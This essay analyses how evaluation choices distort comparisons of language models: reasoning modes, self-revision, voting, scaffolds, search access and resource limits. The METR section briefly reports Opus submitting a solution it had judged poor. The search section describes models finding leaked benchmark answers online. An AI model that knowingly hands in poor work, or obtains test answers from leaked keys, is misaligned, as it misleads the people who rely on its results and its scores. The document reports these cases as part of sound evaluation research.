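In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, turning on reasoning mode raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points. Among the models that could make use of reasoning, stronger ones gained more. On a task like this, comparing models without reasoning makes them look closer in accuracy than they are in normal use.

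Reasoning made little difference on tasks that can't be worked out step by step. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how particular people would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most two points and took 3 to 21 times as long. *JaleesBench* (2026) rates models as spiritual companions. Turning on reasoning changed the scores of three models by no more than 0.05, compared with a gap of more than 0.5 between the best and worst, and did not change their order.

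Reasoning can also lower accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a string of letters reads the same in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. A model that already makes few errors has little to gain from a long chain of steps, and each extra step can introduce a new error.

Reasoning also affects how well a model uses the instructions in its prompt. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models a few numbers drawn at random around an unknown average, and asked for the next one. Some prompts also described where the average was likely to be. The best estimate is a weighted average,

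estimate = (c·m + n·ȳ) / (c + n)

where m is the average in the description, ȳ is the average of the n numbers, and c is how many numbers the description is worth. Suppose the description gives 510 and is worth 36 numbers, and four actual numbers average 560. The best estimate is (36 × 510 + 4 × 560) / 40 = 515, very close to the description.

Without reasoning, all five models tested this way, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, made far too little use of such a precise description. With reasoning, four of six models were almost as accurate as the formula. The task is artificial, but the result suggests that a model that has to answer at once may not make full use of a careful standardised prompt.

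The clearest reversal comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its authors compared a trained model with 14 billion parameters against the original version on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition:

| Test condition | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | 10.0% | 26.7% |
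| Reasoning mode on, average of several runs | 45.8% | 22.2% |

With reasoning off, the trained model scored 16.7 points higher, a difference of five of the test's 30 questions. With reasoning on, it scored 23.6 points lower. The book attributes most of the first result to how the scoring program extracted answers from single replies. The second result is the better guide to choosing between these models, because people normally run them with reasoning on.

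### How much reasoning does a setting allow?

Two models can both have reasoning turned on but do very different amounts of it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five families of models using each provider's lightest reasoning setting, and warns that these settings do not use equal amounts of computation. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest setting, "minimal", still allows a little reasoning. Setting names can be misleading in open models too. In Larni and colleagues' tests, the "non-thinking" setting for DeepSeek-R1 only stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately, and the model went on reasoning. Counting the reasoning tokens would reveal both problems.

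Comparing a reasoning model with a separate chat model can mislead, because the two also differ in training. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), some reasoning models scored much lower than chat models from the same developers on "warm restraint", a measure of conversational behaviour. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none got significantly worse with reasoning on and three got significantly better, so the lower scores came from other differences between the models.

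A limit on reply length can turn reasoning into a disadvantage. Manik and Wang allowed 512 tokens for each GSM8K question, and their scoring program could find no answer in 96% to 98% of the replies from Phi-4-Reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model's style of reply and their shared pipeline. The limit probably contributed, because nearly all the replies included the reasoning that this model writes before its answer, which can use up 512 tokens.

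In their results, two models also changed order when the prompt asked for reasoning. Gemma-4-26B-A4B led the smaller Gemma-4-E4B by 77.6% to 75.1% on a weighted average of four tests when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, though that lead could be due to chance. When the prompt included worked examples of reasoning, the larger model trailed by 69.9% to 75.8%. Tight limits of 256 to 1,024 tokens applied throughout, so the order might be different if the models could use more tokens.

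Giving every model the same token limit can favor models that reason more briefly. Qwen3.8-27B used more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning on some of Yang and colleagues' questions. If an evaluator had stopped every model at 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B would have lost credit for those questions, while a model that used fewer tokens could still have answered them correctly.

### Revising an answer without new information

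In the simplest form of self-revision, a model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. Nobody tells it whether the first answer was right. Suppose it gets a share s of questions right at first, then breaks a share b of its right answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones. Its new score is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)f

The score rises only if f/b is greater than s/(1 − s), where f is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, b is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones, and s is its starting score. A model that starts at 50% has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that starts at 95% has to correct them at more than 19 times the rate.

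*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models scored lower after revising their own answers. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4's score on GSM8K dropped from 95.5% to 89.0%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% and GPT-4 only from 82.0% to 80.0%, which widened GPT-4's lead from 6 points to 38. GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions and GPT-3.5 the full set of 1,221, which makes the first lead uncertain but hardly affects the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another plausible option.

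Later work found large losses in programming as well. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), one round of revision raised a model's score on GSM8K by 0.8 points but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 95.1% to 66.5%. Revision fixed four of the model's eight incorrect programs but broke 51 of the 156 correct ones. When the model reviewed an answer only if its confidence was low, it reviewed one program and left it unchanged, so its score stayed at 95.1%.

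*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that revision works if the temperature is zero and the review prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. The paper has no error bars. Those two conditions also can't be enough, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 still lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues tested them at zero temperature with the prompt "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect".

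Models can correct themselves within a single reply. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. They often recovered, including some without special training in reasoning. A test that lets models reason in a single reply therefore already allows some revision, and an extra round of review may have fewer errors left to fix.

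### Revising with outside feedback

Feedback can prevent the damage, but the score then depends on what the feedback contains. When Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment using the answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

Random guessing would produce most of that gain, because the answer key mainly gave the model three attempts instead of one, much as pass@3 does. Each question has five options, so a model that gets one wrong and then guesses among the options it hasn't tried has a 1/4 chance of being right on the first retry and a 1/2 chance over two retries. Guessing would therefore fix half of the 24.2% of questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, raising its score to 87.9%.

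A fair test can include feedback that a user would also have, such as an error message from a program that fails to run. Agents that use tools often get this kind of feedback. Feedback based on the answer key doesn't qualify, because people who need the model's answer don't have the key.

The review prompt can also add instructions that the first prompt left out. On a task that asks for text containing a given set of concepts, revision raised a model's score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the missing instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it. If an evaluator lets only one of two models revise, that model may also be the only one to get complete instructions.

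### Taking a vote

Another way to use several attempts, called self-consistency, is to ask the same question repeatedly at a temperature above zero, so that the replies vary, and keep the most common answer. This needs no feedback, and the model isn't shown its earlier answers.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right with probability p on each independent try. With five tries, the vote is right if at least three are right:

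P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. For p = 0.4 it is about 32%. Voting raises the first model's accuracy and lowers the second's because it favors the answer each model is more likely to give. The gap between them grows from 20 points to about 37.

The result is different if a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose that no two wrong answers ever agree, which is roughly the case when slips in arithmetic lead to different numbers. Two right answers out of five are then enough to win, and a single right answer has a one-in-five chance in a five-way tie:

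| | One answer | Vote of five, two possible answers | Vote of five, wrong answers never agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 68% | 93% |
| Model B | 40% | 32% | 71% |
| Gap | 20 points | 37 points | 21 points |

The table assumes that a given model is equally likely to get every question right. Real models do well on some questions and always fail others, and voting doesn't help with the ones a model always gets wrong. Voting can therefore reverse a ranking. For example, a third model that always gets the same 65% of questions right will beat model A on a single answer but lose to it in a vote of five, even when there are only two possible answers.

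Voting can narrow the gap between models. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions from GSM8K. Voting over 16 samples per question raised the smallest model's score from 70.1% to 80.9%. The largest model had little room to improve and rose from 90.1% to 93.4%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 12.5.

### How Gemini Ultra overtook GPT-4

Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to match human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.04%. On its website, Google compared this with the 86.4% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best published result, and noted that the prompting techniques differed. Bathgate reported in *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* that Gemini outperformed GPT-4.

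GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five exemplars. With five exemplars, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Its 90.04% came from a method that used 32 samples of chain-of-thought reasoning per question. Google also ran GPT-4 with that method and reported the result, so readers of the technical report could compare the two models under the same conditions:

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
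| Five exemplars | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer, Google's own runs | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chain-of-thought samples | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| 32 samples, "uncertainty-routed" | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples, but Gemini Ultra led by the same margin with the last method. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is only about 0.4 points on a test as long as MMLU.

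GPT-4 stayed ahead when both models answered by plain vote over 32 samples, so more computation does not explain the reversal. Gemini Ultra overtook it only with the uncertainty-routed method, which takes the most common answer if enough samples agree and otherwise uses the model's direct answer without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using validation questions. Switching from a plain vote to this method did not improve GPT-4's score. The two methods differ only on questions where too few samples agree, so on those questions Gemini Ultra's direct answers must have been much better than its votes.

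Google's 90.04% is a legitimate measure of how well Gemini Ultra could do under an elaborate procedure, but it was a poor guide to what a user would get from a single reply. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time about wanting a setting that would let a paying user run the method. The website's comparison was the least informative available because it changed both the model and the protocol, even though the report contained scores for both models under each protocol.

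### Did the method help, or the extra computation?

Iterative methods make a model write far more text, and more text can raise accuracy whatever the method. A gain over a single direct answer therefore doesn't show that the method's particular idea was useful. To test that, researchers need to compare the method with a simpler baseline that uses the same amount of computation.

Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their paper, *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, lacks such a baseline. In their method, a small model describes a question from three perspectives (the facts, a reasoner's standpoint and the general principle), notes where these differ, merges them into a summary and answers from that summary. On puzzles that require tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4.1 nano scored 17.6% when it answered directly, close to the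 14.3% expected from guessing, and 85.6% after one round of the method.

One round takes 13 requests before the final answer, and the summary lists who holds what after the swaps. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt would also get the model to write that down, in a single request. Without a comparison with that prompt, nobody can tell how much the three perspectives added. In the full version of the method, which has up to four rounds, GPT-4o mini also judges the summaries and writes some of the text for the next round, so a weaker model's score partly reflects GPT-4o mini's ability.

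The full version of the method also widened GPT-4.1 nano's lead over Qwen2.5 3B on the seven-object puzzle from 8 points to almost 70. That result is useful to someone who plans to run this exact system, but it doesn't show which model would gain more from plain reasoning.

Mirzaei supplied the missing baseline for seven other methods by comparing each method's accuracy with that of a vote that used the same total number of generated tokens. In one of these methods, Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With the largest Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, Self-Refine scored 88.7% and used 1,374 tokens per question. A single chain of thought also scored 88.7%, with 291 tokens, while a vote that used as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 92.3%.

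In 36 comparisons with voting, no method was reliably better, and ten comparisons showed a reliably worse result. In all ten, the model had to judge or rewrite its own work. One of these methods generates eight answers and asks the model to choose the best. Mirzaei compared this directly with voting by counting votes among the same eight answers. On a set of competition problems, the middle-sized model's choices were right 52.0% of the time, while voting was right 69.3% of the time. With the largest model, the difference was under two percentage points and could be due to chance. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge their own answers even better.

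Mirzaei also found that Reflexion can fail unnoticed. The method prompts a model to check its own answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so its Reflexion score was the score of a single attempt.

Debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, has done no better than voting. Huang and colleagues got 83.0% on GSM8K from a debate that used nine replies and 88.2% from a vote among nine replies. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also finds that voting does at least as well as debate, though debate beat a single long chain of reasoning that used the same number of tokens. Whether a method does better at equal computation can therefore depend on which simple alternative it is compared with.

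Some forms of revision may do better than voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide when the model should revise its answer. In six of eight set-ups, it was more accurate than a vote of 512 samples, and it used a small fraction of the tokens. A smaller vote using as many tokens as *CoRefine* would probably not have changed that result, since voting rarely gets worse with more samples on questions that a model usually gets right. The largest gains, of 13 to 17 percentage points, came on a competition with only 30 problems, so they amount to four or five problems.

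Whether two methods use equal computation also depends on how computation is measured. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the model wrote. Choosing the best of eight answers also requires reading all eight again, and including the tokens read increased that method's deficit on the competition problems from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the middle-sized model. Measuring time would favour voting further where a computer can generate the samples in parallel, because each round of revision has to wait for the one before.

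## What changes when models may look things up or work as agents?

If a model may search for information, its score depends on what it can find as well as on what it remembers. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly from memory and searches for the rest. If each search leads to a correct answer with probability r, its open-book score is

k + (1 − k)r

Model A has k = 0.50 and r = 0.40, so it scores 50% closed-book and 70% open-book. Model B has k = 0.30 and r = 0.70, so it scores 30% and 79%. Both results are correct, though A leads by 20 points without search and trails by 9 points with it.

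The closed-book score is the better guide for a program that has no internet connection or no time to search. It is also easier to reproduce, because web pages and search rankings change while a model's parameters stay the same. But it doesn't measure whether the model can write a good query, tell a reliable page from an unreliable one, or combine facts from several documents. An open-book score depends on those skills, but it doesn't separate answers the model knew from answers it found. Two models can both score 75% when one knew most of the answers and the other looked most of them up, and the second would score lower than the first if the search failed.

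The formula leaves out two common failures. A model may not search when it has high confidence in a wrong answer, and a model that would have answered correctly without searching may answer wrongly after reading an inaccurate page.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields, chosen so that a quick web search wouldn't answer them. Tools still help, though. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The model missed 43.2% of the questions without tools, so the net gain of 7.9 points equals about 18% of those misses.

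"With tools" meant the model could search, fetch pages, run code and work through up to three million tokens, with the software condensing its context every 50,000 tokens. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore have come from calculation or from working longer, rather than from search.

Comparing scores across test conditions can exaggerate progress. Suppose a newer model scores 74% with tools. That would be about 17 points above Mythos Preview's closed-book score but only about 9 points above its score with tools, so nearly half of the apparent 17-point improvement would come from the change in test conditions.

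On some tasks, tools affect scores far more than the choice between leading models does. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports results on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 realistic tasks with PDF files. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8%, ahead of GPT-5.5's 24.9%, but it reached 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. The tools probably helped it read and process the files rather than find new facts, so scores can differ widely with and without tools even when a test supplies all the necessary documents.

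### When a search finds the answer key

A model that can search the web may find the test's answers there. Benchmark makers usually publish their questions, and other people copy them into datasets, papers and discussions. Searching for a distinctive phrase from a question may turn up one of these copies with the answer beside it. This is an ordinary way to research a question, so a model can find the answer without trying to cheat.

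Evaluators can block the sites they know about, but Epoch AI points out that they have to keep updating the list because the web is so large. For the test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked both the search and page-fetching tools from known sources that discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged answers that seemed to come from such sources. Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong answers.

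These measures can still leave the score too high or too low. If the checks missed 50 leaked answers to questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the score would rise by two points, a quarter of the gain from tools. Marking a leaked answer wrong can make the score too low, because the model might have solved the question without the leak.

When models can search the web, leaked answers help some more than others, which skews comparisons. A model that searches more thoroughly will find more leaks, and two developers may block different sites. The same model's score can also rise over time as more copies of the questions appear online. In closed-book tests, a model may have memorised leaked answers during training, but the number it has memorised is fixed once training ends.

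A model can also get test answers through its scaffold. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that the benchmark's official few-shot agent loads worked examples that overlap with the test set.

### The scaffold decides what the model sees

When a model works as an agent, the scaffold first sends it instructions, a list of tools and the task. Each time the model calls a tool, the scaffold adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back, until the model submits an answer or runs out of time or tokens.

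The model receives only what the scaffold sends, so the scaffold is part of the context, much like the notes that a context optimiser adds to a prompt. The scaffold also controls what is removed from the context. For example, when the text grows too long, it may delete the oldest tool results, including a fact that the agent found early and needs at the end. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

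### Five models with three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that can require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting the data. The three scaffolds work as follows:

- **ReAct** is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
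- **Planner–actor–rater** splits the work into three roles. A planner writes a short plan without using tools, an actor carries it out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a full plan without tools, then starts a fresh request in which the model follows the plan.

The same model played every role within a scaffold. With each scaffold, each model made three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, for a planned total of 6,255 attempts. GAIA's own program marked the answers.

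The table shows accuracy on Level 2. An error in the connection to Anthropic's models ended 314 attempts across both levels, all with the two planning scaffolds. The main figures count these attempts as wrong, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
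| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |

Starace's main result is a 28-point gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds, calculated without the failed attempts. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points.

The real gap is probably between the two. Counting the failures as wrong penalizes the scaffold for a connection fault. Leaving them out probably makes the remaining set easier, because the error tended to occur in long attempts, after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the context. Opus lost 43 attempts this way with the planner–actor–rater scaffold. If half had succeeded, its accuracy would have been 78% and the gap 22 points.

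The treatment of failed attempts also affects the ranking. If they count as wrong, the order hardly depends on the scaffold. The only change is that GPT-5.5 and Gemini swap places under planner-then-executor. If failed attempts are left out, GPT-5.5 leads under ReAct, Opus under planner–actor–rater, and Gemini under planner-then-executor. Two of the ten pairs of models then reverse between any two scaffolds, for a Kendall's tau of 0.6. Opus goes from 21 points behind GPT-5.5 to six points ahead. The six-point lead could be chance, but the 21-point deficit is much too large for that.

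On Level 2, Sonnet and Haiku come fourth and fifth with every scaffold, however one counts the failures.

Haiku had the largest gap on Level 1 when the failures were counted as wrong. It scored 45.9% with ReAct and with planner–actor–rater, but 22.6% with planner-then-executor. The other four models had gaps of 4 to 13 points.

### Was it the loop or the tools?

The ReAct scaffold had different tools from the two planning scaffolds, so comparing it with either of them changes both the tools and the structure of the loop. ReAct used a web browser that kept its state between steps, while the planning scaffolds used a search tool that relied on each provider's own search service where available. ReAct also had no text editor.

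The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a cleaner comparison. Between them, Opus's Level 2 gap shrinks to 4 points, or 1 point excluding the failed attempts. Haiku still did 20 to 26 points better with the rater, and Gemini did 11 points better without it. The differences for the other three models could be due to chance.

Much of Opus's 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools, which are part of the scaffold. If so, a developer may gain more by giving Opus a better search tool than by designing an elaborate loop. The tools might also explain why ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, since browsing a site step by step takes more calls than reading search results.

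Different search tools could also expose the models to different leaked answers. Starace used GAIA's validation set, whose answers are public, so a model could have memorised some of them or found them online. Starace argues that memorisation alone can't explain the results because accuracy varied with the scaffold. This doesn't rule out leaks through search, which could also vary with the scaffold.

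Reasoning mode was off throughout. The registered plan was to leave it on, but a pilot showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A planning scaffold makes the model write out a plan before acting, which reasoning mode already does to some extent. So the scaffold's advantage over ReAct might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how people normally use these models for difficult tasks.

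Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level had incomplete data, all of them with Claude models. Besides the connection error, some attempts ended because the text grew too long, a PDF had too many pages or a content filter stopped the reply. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are complete, so they are easier to interpret than the larger gaps for the Claude models.

### Are stronger models less sensitive to the scaffold?

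Starace predicted that the three strongest models (GPT-5.5, Gemini and Opus) would have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku. A capable model might work around a clumsy scaffold without the extra guidance a weaker one would need.

In these data, scaffolds clearly affect some language models more than others. Starace fitted one statistical model in which each scaffold helps every language model equally and another in which the effect can differ. The second fitted far better, and the chance of such an improvement would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the effects were equal.

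But the differences don't follow the predicted pattern. Excluding failed attempts, the Level 1 gaps fall as the Claude models get stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and warned that scaffold effects may not shrink as models improve. One possible reason is that on hard tasks a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability. Another is that Opus was close to its maximum on the easier questions, which left little room for a gap.

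The rejection depends heavily on Opus. On Level 2, the three strongest models have an average gap of 17 points and the other two an average of 24, which fits the original prediction. With the failed attempts counted as wrong, the averages are 12 and 15. GPT-5.5's gap is only 6 points, and none of the differences between its scaffolds is statistically significant. (Starace notes that the confidence interval for this gap narrowly excludes zero. But a highest score minus a lowest score can't be negative, so that would usually happen even if all three scaffolds were equally good.)

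Opus also looks sensitive mainly because it is compared with ReAct. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the Level 2 gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are 26, 4 and 1 points, so the weakest of the three is by far the most sensitive. Gemini is the exception, with an 11-point gap. The experiment shows that a strong model can be sensitive to its scaffold, but five models and one unequal baseline are too little evidence to establish how sensitivity changes with ability.

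### Do specialised coding scaffolds do better?

In February 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI develop for their own models, did not outperform METR's own general scaffolds. Critics had suggested that METR would get longer time horizons if it used either product. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time.

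METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct. Before each step, it prompts the model once for a strategy, several times for possible actions, and several more times to rate those actions. It then carries out only the highest-rated one.

To estimate the role of chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex performed worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

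METR also checked possible reasons for the lack of improvement. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. In some runs, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-marked those. In others, problems seemed to arise because the products were designed for interactive use. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user. In one run with Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

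This is good evidence against a large advantage for the specialised products, but it can't rule out a moderate one. METR said that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better with Codex, though probably without more than doubling the time horizon. The baseline was also strong, because METR compared the products with the more suitable of its two default scaffolds for each model. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

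### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) aimed to replace a full benchmark with a smaller set of tasks. Using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, it found that rankings are easier to predict than scores when the scaffold changes.

In the most relevant test, Ndzomga set aside every agent that used one scaffold, chose a set of tasks using the remaining agents, and then used those tasks to predict the full results of the agents set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average Kendall's tau between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.80, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Scores were harder to predict than rankings, and the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65), down from 90% when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time regardless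 of scaffold.

Ndzomga's method predicts how an agent will rank on the full benchmark from its results on part of that benchmark, with the same scaffold both times. Starace cites this as evidence that the order of agents stays stable when scaffolds change, but the predictions can be accurate even if the order changes. Suppose model A scores 60% with one scaffold and 40% with another, while model B scores 50% with both. A good selection of tasks would rank A first with the first scaffold and B first with the second, so the predictions would be perfect even though the models had changed places. Seven of the eight benchmarks also include only two scaffolds, so most of the variety in scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks that includes 23 scaffolds.

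*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compares the same models under four scaffolds on retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, came between them under a third and finished last under the fourth. Its score varied by up to 26.7 points. However, the scores imply that there were only 15 tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks. Repeating a single run could change a score by about two tasks. The comparison shows how a ranking might depend on the scaffold, but it is too small to show how often that happens.

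One run of an agent on all seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard typically costs about $800. Ndzomga's method could make larger tests affordable by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserves most of the ranking. On a typical benchmark, an evaluator could then test a model with two scaffolds for less than the price of one full run.

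### What could explain the different results?

On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

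These gaps need not conflict with METR's result, because they come from a different kind of comparison. Epoch AI and Starace report the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. That difference grows as evaluators try more scaffolds, and a single bad one can make it large. METR compared two well-developed scaffolds that each suited the model. Prompts show a similar pattern, in that a bad prompt can lower a model's score by many points, while several good ones give almost the same score.

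The tools a scaffold provides also matter. An agent that needs to process a PDF may fail without Python, however well the scaffold organises its work. But if two coding scaffolds both let the model read files, edit them and run commands, the model can do most of the same things with either. Starace's results for Opus fit this explanation, since Opus had similar scores with the two planning scaffolds and scored much lower only with the scaffold that had different tools.

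Improvements in the models may also have reduced the need for elaborate scaffolds. Developers increasingly train models to use tools over many steps, so a newer model may plan and check its work in a simple loop, while an older one needed explicit instructions to do so. Epoch AI observed that scaffolds affect weaker models most, which is consistent with this. The gap between scaffolds was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11 points for GPT-5, but this is weak support because the two figures come from different sets of scaffolds.

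As with tuned prompts, a large change in scores needn't change a ranking. In Starace's Level 2 data, the choice of scaffold reordered the three strongest models but never moved Sonnet or Haiku above them.

### Effort settings and hardware

Two agents with the same tools and a similar scaffold may still be tested under different conditions, such as different effort settings. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's launch comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but Fable ran at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon at "Medium". The eight-point lead therefore reflects the difference in settings as well as the difference between the models.

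More effort might raise Carbon's score, but it might not. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh, and the average task cost $44.70 at maximum, compared with $6.72 at High. Claude Opus 5.5 at its own maximum setting scored nearly the same as Fable at High but cost $12.82 per task, almost twice as much, even though its price per token is half of Fable's.

The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that one of its models scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that many evaluators use.

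The computer that runs the agent's code can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six settings for computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same Claude model and scaffold. The score was six points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources for each task.

Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes. Under the strict limits, a brief rise in memory use could stop a task, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1% without a significant change in the score, mostly because the agent would have failed those tasks anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large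 software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

Resource limits can favour one model over another because models approach the same task differently. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a standard collection of data-analysis packages, which can use up the available memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematical code themselves and need much less memory. Both approaches work under a generous memory limit, but the first can fail under a tight one.

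The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under three points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched the resources.

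## What counts as treating two models equally?

Two evaluators who are trying to be fair can pick different winners because they make different things equal. They might give both models the same prompt, the same effort at finding a good prompt, the same budget or the same practice before the test.

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions with three prompts. The first is the standard prompt for the test, and the third asks for reasoning. A replies briefly to all three, but B writes several pages when asked to reason, which makes it four times as expensive to run.

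| | Prompt 1 (standard) | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B's score | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| A's cost per question | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| B's cost per question | 1 cent | 1 cent | 4 cents |

To keep the example simple, assume that the test is long enough for chance to play no part. As before, s(m, p) is the score of model m with prompt p, and c(m, p) is now its cost per question. Six rules for a fair comparison give these results:

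| Rule | Score of model m | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | s(m, p₁) | 70 | 60 |
| Average over n prompts | (1/n) Σ s(m, pᵢ) | 70 | 68 |
| Best prompt for each model | s(m, p*ₘ), where the same search finds each p*ₘ | 70 | 78 |
| Developer's settings | s(m, dₘ), where the developer chooses dₘ | 70 | 78, if B's developer recommends prompt 3 |
| Equal cost | Highest s(m, p) with c(m, p) no more than 1 cent | 70 | 66 |
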